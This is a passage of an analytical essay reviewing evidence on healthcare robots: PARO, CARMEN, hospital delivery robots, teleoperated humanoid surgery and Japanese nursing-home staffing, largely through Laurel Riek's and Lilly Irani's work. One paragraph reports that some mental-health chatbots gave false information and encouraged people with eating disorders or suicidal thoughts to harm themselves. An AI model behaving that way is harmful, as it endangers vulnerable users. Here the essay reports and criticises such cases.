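Class II status is not evidence that PARO helps people with dementia. *PARO Robot-AIST*, SAEM's exhibitor entry for PARO at a 2026 emergency medicine conference, mentions the classification and calls the seal "a proven clinical intervention". The trials do not support so strong a claim. Riek cites Shimshaw and colleagues, who want regulators to review healthcare robots before sale for qualities such as privacy, safety, reliability and usability. That would protect patients from bad robots, but a robot could pass on all four and still not improve anyone's health.

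### Applying the standard to CARMEN

Riek's standard also applies to robots from her own laboratory. CARMEN is a home robot for people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia, which can impair memory, attention and planning. Her team presented it at a 2024 conference on human-robot interaction, where their paper was nominated for best paper. UC San Diego said that CARMEN could "one day" improve access to care and make patients more independent, and praised how quickly the team could build advice from clinicians and users into it.

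The announcement describes the robot's design and possible benefits, but it gives no number of participants, period of use, health measure or comparison group, so it offers no evidence of clinical effectiveness. A trial that met Riek's standard would compare people using CARMEN with people given the same exercises by a CARMEN that didn't move. A third group could use a workbook or tablet, since a cheaper way to deliver the exercises might work just as well. The researchers would need to measure how well people managed at home, preferably months later, because the novelty of PARO wore off within ten weeks.

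### The full cost

Even a small benefit may be worth buying if it is cheap. Mervin, Moyle and colleagues (2018), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Using PARO, a Therapeutic Robotic Seal, to Reduce Agitation*, calculated costs for the Australian trial. Compared with usual care, PARO cost $50.47 more per resident and the switched-off seal $37.26 more. Each point of improvement on the staff's agitation questionnaire cost $13.01 with PARO and $12.85 with the switched-off seal.

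These figures imply improvements of about 3.9 and 2.9 points on a scale from 14 to 70. Mervin and colleagues judged both seals cost-effective because group activities and sensory treatments cost much more per point. But agitation did not differ significantly between the groups, so the seals may not have produced the improvement that the $13 figure assumes. The low cost per resident is a better argument for the seals than the cost per point.

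The main drawback of robots that do part of the staff's work may be the extra work they create. Riek warns administrators to look beyond the costs of purchase, maintenance and training, and compares robots to electronic health records. Hospitals bought those systems on the promise that they would save clinicians and patients time. Riek writes that many were so badly designed and fit so poorly with how staff already worked that they created more work, raised costs and harmed patients.

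More recent observations suggest the problem persists. Georgadarellis and colleagues spent 53 hours watching nurses and other staff at a large teaching hospital in New England, mostly in 2023. Nurses on every unit kept paper notes in addition to using the electronic system. One folded a sheet of printer paper into six sections and wrote a checklist for each patient. In critical cases, emergency staff recorded events on a form three pages wide because it let them write down several things at once, and someone scanned it later.

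The analogy with robots holds where a machine depends on people to give it information or supplies, or where one group does the extra work while another gets the benefit. It is weaker in other respects, because a records system has to cover a whole hospital to be much use, whereas a hospital can try a delivery robot on one ward and send it back. A robot also takes up room in corridors and lifts, which software doesn't.

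### Four questions for administrators

Riek adapts her advice from a guide to electronic records by the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US government body. She says administrators should first ask whether the hospital and the robot are ready for each other. She imagines a robot that fetches supplies to save nurses time. At busy hours, people and objects block its sensors, so its deliveries arrive late and create more work for the nurses.

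This could easily happen. Suppose the robot makes 30 deliveries a day and each saves a nurse a six-minute walk. When a delivery is late, someone spends 12 minutes chasing it or finding a substitute. Staff also spend 45 minutes a day loading, unloading and rescuing the robot.

| Invented example, minutes per day | 10 late deliveries | 13 late deliveries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walking saved | 180 | 180 |
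| Lost to late deliveries | −120 | −156 |
| Spent tending the robot | −45 | −45 |
| Net result | **+15** | **−21** |

Three more late deliveries turn a small gain into a loss, even without counting what the hospital pays for the robot. An administrator would see a gain in both cases if they left out the time spent tending the robot or counted only completed deliveries, which number 30 either way.

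Riek also wants administrators to state why they want a robot, how they will introduce it and how they will measure success. If nurses lose time because supplies are hard to find, a robot may not help. Georgadarellis and colleagues watched a nurse search a supply closet for five to ten minutes without finding the part she needed. In another case, shelf labels listed items by codes such as "A1A1", and staff didn't know what some of the items were, so better labels would be a cheaper first step than a robot.

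Riek's third question is how to select a robot. She advises administrators to look beyond what each one can do, but acknowledged in 2017 that they had no definitive guidelines for choosing. Her last question is how to avoid unintended consequences, for which she recommends six safeguards:

- Define the robot's scope and set clear goals.
- Involve the people it affects from the start.
- Write a detailed plan for introducing it, but keep the plan simple enough to follow.
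- Give users several ways to report problems, and act on what they report.
- Choose measures of success in advance and keep checking them.
- Support continual improvement after the robot arrives.

These are sensible, though most would apply to any new equipment. Choosing the measures in advance probably matters most, because a hospital that has already bought a robot will be tempted to pick whichever number looks good. Involving staff can also prevent expensive mistakes. The emergency department that Georgadarellis and colleagues observed had spent $23,000 tethering cables together so that nurses would stop taking them. Within about two weeks, staff had cut many of the cables free with surgical shears because they needed them for patients.

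### Do delivery robots save staff time?

Riek considers transport one of the tasks best suited to robots, so robots that do it should have the best chance of paying for themselves. The evidence from hospitals is encouraging but weak. Georgadarellis and colleagues cite a 2011 study of TUG, a delivery robot, in which a medical centre reduced the time from checking a medicine to delivering it. The time from order to label printing also fell, which a delivery robot could not have caused, so other changes in the pharmacy probably helped. In one pilot, the robot Moxi delivered medicines four times faster than staff did, but the figure for staff was anecdotal.

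The same paper gives a stronger figure for automated cabinets that store and dispense medicines, which saved an average of 32 minutes per eight-hour shift in dispensing and preparation. The cabinets stay in one place, so they don't have to cross a crowded ward, and nurses already have to go to them.

Georgadarellis and colleagues identified 78 barriers to using robots and similar technology in nursing, including cramped rooms, spills, unreliable Wi-Fi and constant interruptions. They concluded that robots currently suit background roles best, which agrees with Riek's preference for fetching and carrying. However, they saw few robots in use, inferred most of the barriers from other equipment, and observed only one hospital, during the day.

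In *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) tested the economics of delivery more directly with a computer simulation. They used 33,079 real transport requests from a university hospital in Freiburg, Germany. Rules assigned each request to a human porter or a robot based on factors such as the deadline, which porters were free and how busy the lifts were. Unlike many earlier models, theirs also scheduled the work that robots create for porters, who had to load and receive goods, help with cleaning and rescue robots that failed.

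Adding two robots made the service slightly worse. The share of late or incomplete deliveries rose by 0.37 percentage points overall and by 0.82 points for urgent requests. Supporting the robots took 56.4 minutes of porters' time per 100 beds per day. The time that porters had free in blocks of at least ten minutes fell by 11.5 minutes. Siwek and Świetlicka count longer blocks because a porter can't do much with scattered spare minutes. Even a long block would not automatically help patients, since a porter can't take over a nurse's work.

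The simulation cannot show that robots would fail in Freiburg, because the researchers had no data on the hospital's staffing, deadlines or the contents of each delivery and had to assume them. A later version with more realistic travel, run 2,160 times under different conditions, also showed no stable gain from robots. The lifts often mattered more. In one scenario without robots, doubling the lift capacity cut late deliveries from 55% to 3%.

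## Overstated claims about what robots can do and why care needs them

A hospital may buy a disappointing robot because someone exaggerated what it could do, or because its managers believed that only robots could solve their staffing problems. In 2017 Riek warned mainly about exaggerated claims about what robots can do. In *The Future Is Rosie?* (2025), Riek and Lilly Irani dispute common claims about why workplaces need robots. Irani is a social scientist at UC San Diego who has studied the human work behind AI data.

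### Demonstrations and the people behind them

Riek wrote in 2017 that many robot demonstrations "remain demos" and fail outside tightly controlled conditions. She thought this was especially serious in healthcare because care settings are varied and crowded. Most people know robots from films and other media, which rarely show what real ones are like, so she asked robot makers to help users form realistic expectations. She still thought robots could be a "game changer" for health.

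Engineers can mislead themselves too. Riek and Irani cite the ethnographer Both, who spent three years with a self-driving car team in Berlin. Some of the roboticists split driving into subtasks such as sensing, navigation and planning, which let them believe they would soon have a complete system. But the chance of failure grows with each step a task requires. If bringing someone a glass of water takes five steps, and a robot manages each step 95% of the time, it will complete the job only about 77% of the time.

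Riek and Irani write that many advanced robots in real use are "fauxtomation", meaning that they appear to run by themselves but depend on hidden human work. "Robot wranglers" either steer the machine or follow it and fix it when it breaks. Even a poor Wi-Fi connection can stop a robot. According to Riek and Irani, roboticists know that they need wranglers for everything from school visits to events with world leaders, but rarely discuss it. Riek and Irani give examples but no count, so it is unclear how many hospital robots work this way.

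Published evidence on robots already in hospitals is scarce. Tulk Jesso, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *The translation and implementation of robotics and embodied AI in healthcare*, introduce a set of articles and conclude that companies sell more healthcare robots than researchers have evaluated. They say they found no peer-reviewed evidence that the delivery robots TUG and Moxi are useful, although many American health systems have them. That claim may be slightly too strong, given the 2011 study of TUG's delivery times, but one study is very little evidence for such a common product. Nurses who discussed the robots on Reddit were neutral about TUG and mostly very negative about Moxi. People with complaints are probably more likely to post, so this is weak evidence of what nurses in general think.

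### Humanoids in hospitals

Some of the boldest predictions are about humanoid robots. All the results below on humanoids in hospitals come from teleoperated robots, and none comes from Riek's laboratory.

In *Humanoids in Hospitals*, Atar, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried seven medical procedures with a Unitree G1, a fairly small commercial humanoid. Operators without clinical training controlled the robot, which was tested on manikins, simulators and practice pads rather than patients.

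| Task | Teleoperated humanoid | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squeezing a ventilation bag: breaths of the right volume | 93%, with a person holding the mask | 53%, 80% and 93% for three people |
| Guiding a needle into a vessel by ultrasound | 70% | 90% for experienced anaesthetists, 36% for untrained students |
| Passing a suture needle through a pad | 44% | 86% for a specialised suturing robot |
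| Cutting an opening in the windpipe | 30% full success, 40% cut too short | None |

The comparison figures for needles and sutures come from other studies, so they are only a rough guide. In the remaining 30% of windpipe cuts, the robot damaged tissue it should have left alone. It was also too weak to hold a patient's airway open for a breathing tube, so a person had to help pull. When it held a stethoscope, its vibrations partly masked body sounds.

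In *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (2026), Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins had a G1 humanoid robot hold the camera while a surgeon operated on a cadaver's sinuses. The robot was strapped to a chair, and a trained researcher controlled its arm. The view stayed steady and the surgeon finished the operation, but he called the robot's work "nowhere near the quality" of a human assistant's. The robot sometimes pressed hard enough to endanger a living patient, and the researcher couldn't feel this through the controls. Cho and colleagues write that predictions of humanoids capable of surgery within years "lack empirical grounding".

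In *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026) report the most advanced trial so far, in which a surgeon removed the gallbladders of two live pigs by controlling a humanoid robot from a console. The surgeon spent 56 minutes at the controls in the first operation and 32 in the second, not counting pauses. The team had to recalibrate or reposition the robot eight times in the first and four times in the second. Surgeons placed the clips on the duct and artery by hand because no clip applier would fit the robot. The second pig had minor bleeding and some spilled bile, which the team controlled.

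Before the operations, 13 surgeons had moved pegs across a board, a standard training exercise. They took an average of 118 seconds with the da Vinci Xi, an established surgical robot, and 560 seconds with the humanoid, and made about five times as many errors with the humanoid. They did better with the humanoid than with hand-held instruments, but that comparison is weak because they may have been unused to the jointed hand-held tools in the study. They had practised with those tools for only about five minutes, and averaged 878 seconds with them on a task with a usual limit of 300.

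UC San Diego's announcement, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, was more flattering. It credits one of the operations to a "robot-robot team" of two humanoids. Liang and colleagues report that a second humanoid helped only briefly, in the first operation, and that a human gave most of the bedside assistance in both. The announcement also quotes one of the surgeons as saying that the humanoid is just as precise as a specialised surgical robot. But when Liang and colleagues had the humanoid trace a circle 80 mm across, it strayed from the line by about 10 mm, whereas surgical robots in clinical use are accurate to about 1 mm. The university did put "teleoperated" in the headline and acknowledge the recalibrations and the slow pace.

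The successes don't show that a humanoid could do any of this alone, because a person supplied the perception and judgment in each study. Some of the failures came from hardware limits, such as a weak arm, that better software wouldn't fix. A teleoperated robot also can't relieve a shortage of surgeons in the way the university suggests. It might bring a surgeon's skill to a remote town, but the operation would still take up the time of the surgeon and a bedside assistant.

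Nettleton, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward*, observed the trial of a teleoperated robot in a working neurological ward in Finland. They describe the nursing that emerged there as "robocentric".

### What generative AI might change

Riek has been cautious about generative AI, but not dismissive. In 2023, when ChatGPT was still new, she said in UC San Diego's *The future of AI is ... nuanced*, "We can build anything, but that doesn't mean we should". She was more concerned about privacy and the effects on individuals and communities than about whether the technology would work.

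Two years later, she and Irani wrote that foundation models, large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks, could help robots understand language and cope with new situations. They said recent work suggested "substantial leaps forward in capability". But they also saw "possibly insurmountable" problems, because robots don't have enough real-world data to learn from, people's surroundings keep changing, sensors are unreliable and hardware breaks.

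These reasons don't justify the word "insurmountable." They explain why a robot will sometimes fail, but a robot can still be useful if its mistakes are rare and easy to fix.

### Five arguments for automation

Even a robot that works well may be the wrong answer to a staffing problem. Riek and Irani try to refute five arguments they often hear from other technologists: nobody wants these jobs, labour shortages make robots necessary, robots will assist workers without replacing them, automation will create new and better jobs, and it will give everyone more leisure. They use inoculation, a method borrowed from union organisers, in which people hear a common argument together with the case against it. They call the result "a motivated literature review", so readers can expect it to collect evidence for one side.

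### Does nobody want these jobs?

People who make this argument assume that some work is dirty, dangerous or dull by nature and that those who do it would be glad to stop. Riek and Irani agree that robots should clear mines and hazardous waste, but they argue that in most other cases bad conditions make the work unpleasant. Looking after an old person can be safe and rewarding if the worker has proper equipment, enough time and decent pay, and if others respect their skill. A dull job may become more interesting if workers can set their own pace.

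Riek and Irani also cite research showing that refuse workers, gravediggers and oil rig workers usually see themselves positively, despite the stigma. Many people in low-status jobs can't safely complain, because they could be fired or even deported, so an engineer can't assume that silent workers have nothing to say about their work. Riek and Irani want the workers themselves to judge which parts of a job to keep, change or eliminate.

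Tulk Jesso and colleagues describe a study by Rafferty and colleagues, who asked nurses how robots and AI might prevent falls in the bathroom. The nurses valued taking patients to the toilet as time with the patient, and wanted to improve it rather than give it to a robot, though an outsider might expect them to be glad to hand the task over.

However, care workers can be proud of their job and love the residents, yet still dread lifting them. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites a Japanese government survey in which 14.3% of people who had left care work gave lower back pain as the reason. Riek and Irani have a strong case against calling whole occupations undesirable, but their case is much weaker against using a robot to take over one harmful task.

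### Do labour shortages make robots necessary?

Riek and Irani accept that worker shortages occur but write that the causes are "rarely technological". People leave or avoid jobs because of low pay, heavy workloads, forced overtime or the cost of childcare. Talk of a crisis, in which employers can't find enough workers and machines must therefore do the work, makes robots look like the only option. Money that could have gone into recruiting and training people then goes into developing robots.

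Their main example is mental health care, where many countries have too few professionals. They attribute this to poor funding for counselling, low reimbursement from insurers and stigma against the profession. Companies offered chatbots as a way to widen access without addressing any of these causes. Some chatbots gave false information, encouraged people with eating disorders to starve themselves, or encouraged suicidal people to harm themselves.

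These cases show that companies put dangerous products in front of vulnerable people, but not how often chatbots cause harm or whether users fare worse than similar people who get no help. Somebody facing a long wait for a therapist needs to know both. Funding more therapists would be a better remedy, but patients need help now and training therapists takes years.

In Japan, low pay and an ageing population both contribute to the shortage of care workers. Eggleston and colleagues report that care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 7% more than the average minimum wage. Care work had about twice as many job offers per applicant as the average for all jobs. These figures fit Riek and Irani's explanation well. But 29.3% of the population was 65 or older in 2024, the working-age population is shrinking, and officials expect a shortfall of 570,000 care workers by 2040.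 Higher pay would attract some people, but many would have to come from other employers who are also short of staff. Nursing homes also can't charge more to fund the raises, because the government fixes their prices.

### Will robots assist workers without replacing them?

Many roboticists say they want to augment human work, not automate it. Robots would do the lifting, fetching and repetitive tasks, while people concentrated on creativity and problem solving. Riek and Irani argue that employers can't keep augmentation and automation separate for long. They cite Raisch and Krakowski's account of human resources staff at the bank JP Morgan Chase and perfumers at the fragrance company Symrise, who worked closely with AI tools meant to help them. After a year, the tools had learned enough from the staff to automate key elements of their jobs.

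Riek and Irani also argue that many robots don't assist anyone. They have heard of machines in hospitals and factories that became "million dollar coat racks" because they were hard to use, needed constant maintenance or didn't fit the work. In a case they take from Wright's research, a Japanese nursing home tried Hug, a robot that helps move residents, for example from a bed to a wheelchair. Riek and Irani call it a great idea in theory because it might prevent serious back injuries, but within days it was in a closet. Residents found it uncomfortable, and care workers felt that it took away the most important part of their job, caring for people with their own hands.

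The Hug case is good evidence that workers won't necessarily welcome a machine that spares their backs. But it comes from one home, and it doesn't support Riek and Irani's claim that assistance turns into replacement, because the robot ended up in a closet and replaced nobody. The Chase and Symrise cases are more relevant to that claim, but both involved software that learned from office and laboratory work, and a lifting robot wouldn't necessarily learn a care worker's job in the same way. Lifting patients still injures staff, so a home that rejects Hug needs another way to protect its staff.

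### What happened to jobs in Japanese nursing homes

Japan offers better evidence on whether robots replace staff because its nursing homes adopted robots early and its government subsidised them. Eggleston and colleagues studied hundreds of homes using a national survey from 2017. Simply comparing homes with and without robots could mislead, since a well-run home might both buy robots and keep its staff, so they used differences in how many robots each prefecture planned to subsidise. Prefectures with and without subsidies looked similar beforehand, so any difference in staffing that followed from the subsidies was probably due to the robots.

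Homes that adopted robots had less difficulty keeping staff and employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. Using repeated surveys of homes, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025) likewise found in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* that employment and retention rose along with robot use. The link was strongest for non-regular care workers and for monitoring robots, which watch over residents but don't handle them. Lee and colleagues also found that as robots took on certain tasks, staff put more effort into "human touch" work, and homes used fewer restraints and had fewer pressure ulcers. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the economists warn that falls were more common with mobility robots, perhaps because frail residents tried to do more.

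These results are evidence against the claim that care robots generally eliminate jobs, but Japan's rules may partly explain them. The government sets minimum staffing ratios, so a home can't cut staff freely even if a robot does some of their work. The homes are also nonprofits by law. A company with fewer restrictions might use the same robots to save on wages. Higher employment also doesn't necessarily mean more good jobs, since flexible contracts may suit some workers but leave others insecure.

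Eggleston and colleagues conclude that robots "may help" and "may not be detrimental to workers or quality of care", and they ask for more research. Stanford APARC, at their own university, left out this uncertainty in its headline, *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*.

### New jobs and more leisure

Riek and Irani respond to the promise of new and better jobs by citing research that automation has displaced more work than it has created over the past 30 years. They add that many of the new jobs consist of tending unreliable machines. But they don't think automation must make jobs worse, and they describe a machine shop in Chemnitz, Germany, where strong unions help skilled workers keep control of how they use advanced equipment.

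As for leisure, Riek and Irani point to household appliances. Washing machines and dishwashers made chores faster, but standards of cleanliness rose, so American women did not spend less time on housework. Riek and Irani expect employers to assign more work in any time that robots save, unless employees have the power to prevent it.

### What changed between 2017 and 2025

Riek herself used some of these arguments in 2017, when she cited a "substantial healthcare labor shortage" as a reason for robots and wrote that they could be particularly valuable for dirty, dangerous and dull tasks. In 2025 she and Irani treated both ideas as myths when people use them to justify automation in general.

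The two positions don't directly contradict each other. Riek wrote in 2017 about tasks within clinical work, such as removing waste, whereas she and Irani object to dismissing whole jobs. A shortage can also be real without robots being the best response to it. The main change is in how she explains the problem. In 2017 she took the shortage largely as given and asked how robots could help fill it. By 2025 she was asking why people leave these jobs and who gains when an employer buys a machine instead of improving the jobs. Irani co-wrote the later paper, so it is not an exact measure of how far Riek's own views changed.

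Much of Riek's position has stayed the same since 2017, when she wanted users and staff involved from the start and warned that a badly introduced robot could increase nurses' workload. She has also kept testing robots in hospitals. When her team arrived to set up a prototype at a busy North American hospital, the first thing a nurse said was, "Oh, you're here to take my job away." Other staff called the robot cute and took selfies with it. One of them wore a badge reading "Trust Nurses, Not AI", from a campaign by the largest nurses' union in the United States.

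Riek's 2017 list of groups with a stake in healthcare robots did not include unions. She and Irani now argue that a robot can please everyone who takes part in a study and still harm workers if management controls how it is used. They call for slower development, more say for workers in whether and how automation is introduced, and designing for good jobs instead of productivity or profit.

Riek and Irani limit their argument mainly to North America, where they think companies have plenty of money for risky automation and unions have struggled to restrain them. They leave scholars elsewhere to decide whether it applies there. The limit is sensible, though some of their best material on care, including the Hug robot, comes from Japan. Workers' control also doesn't settle every conflict, because nurses may reject a robot that a patient would welcome. Some patients, for instance, would rather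 have a machine's help in the bathroom than a stranger's.
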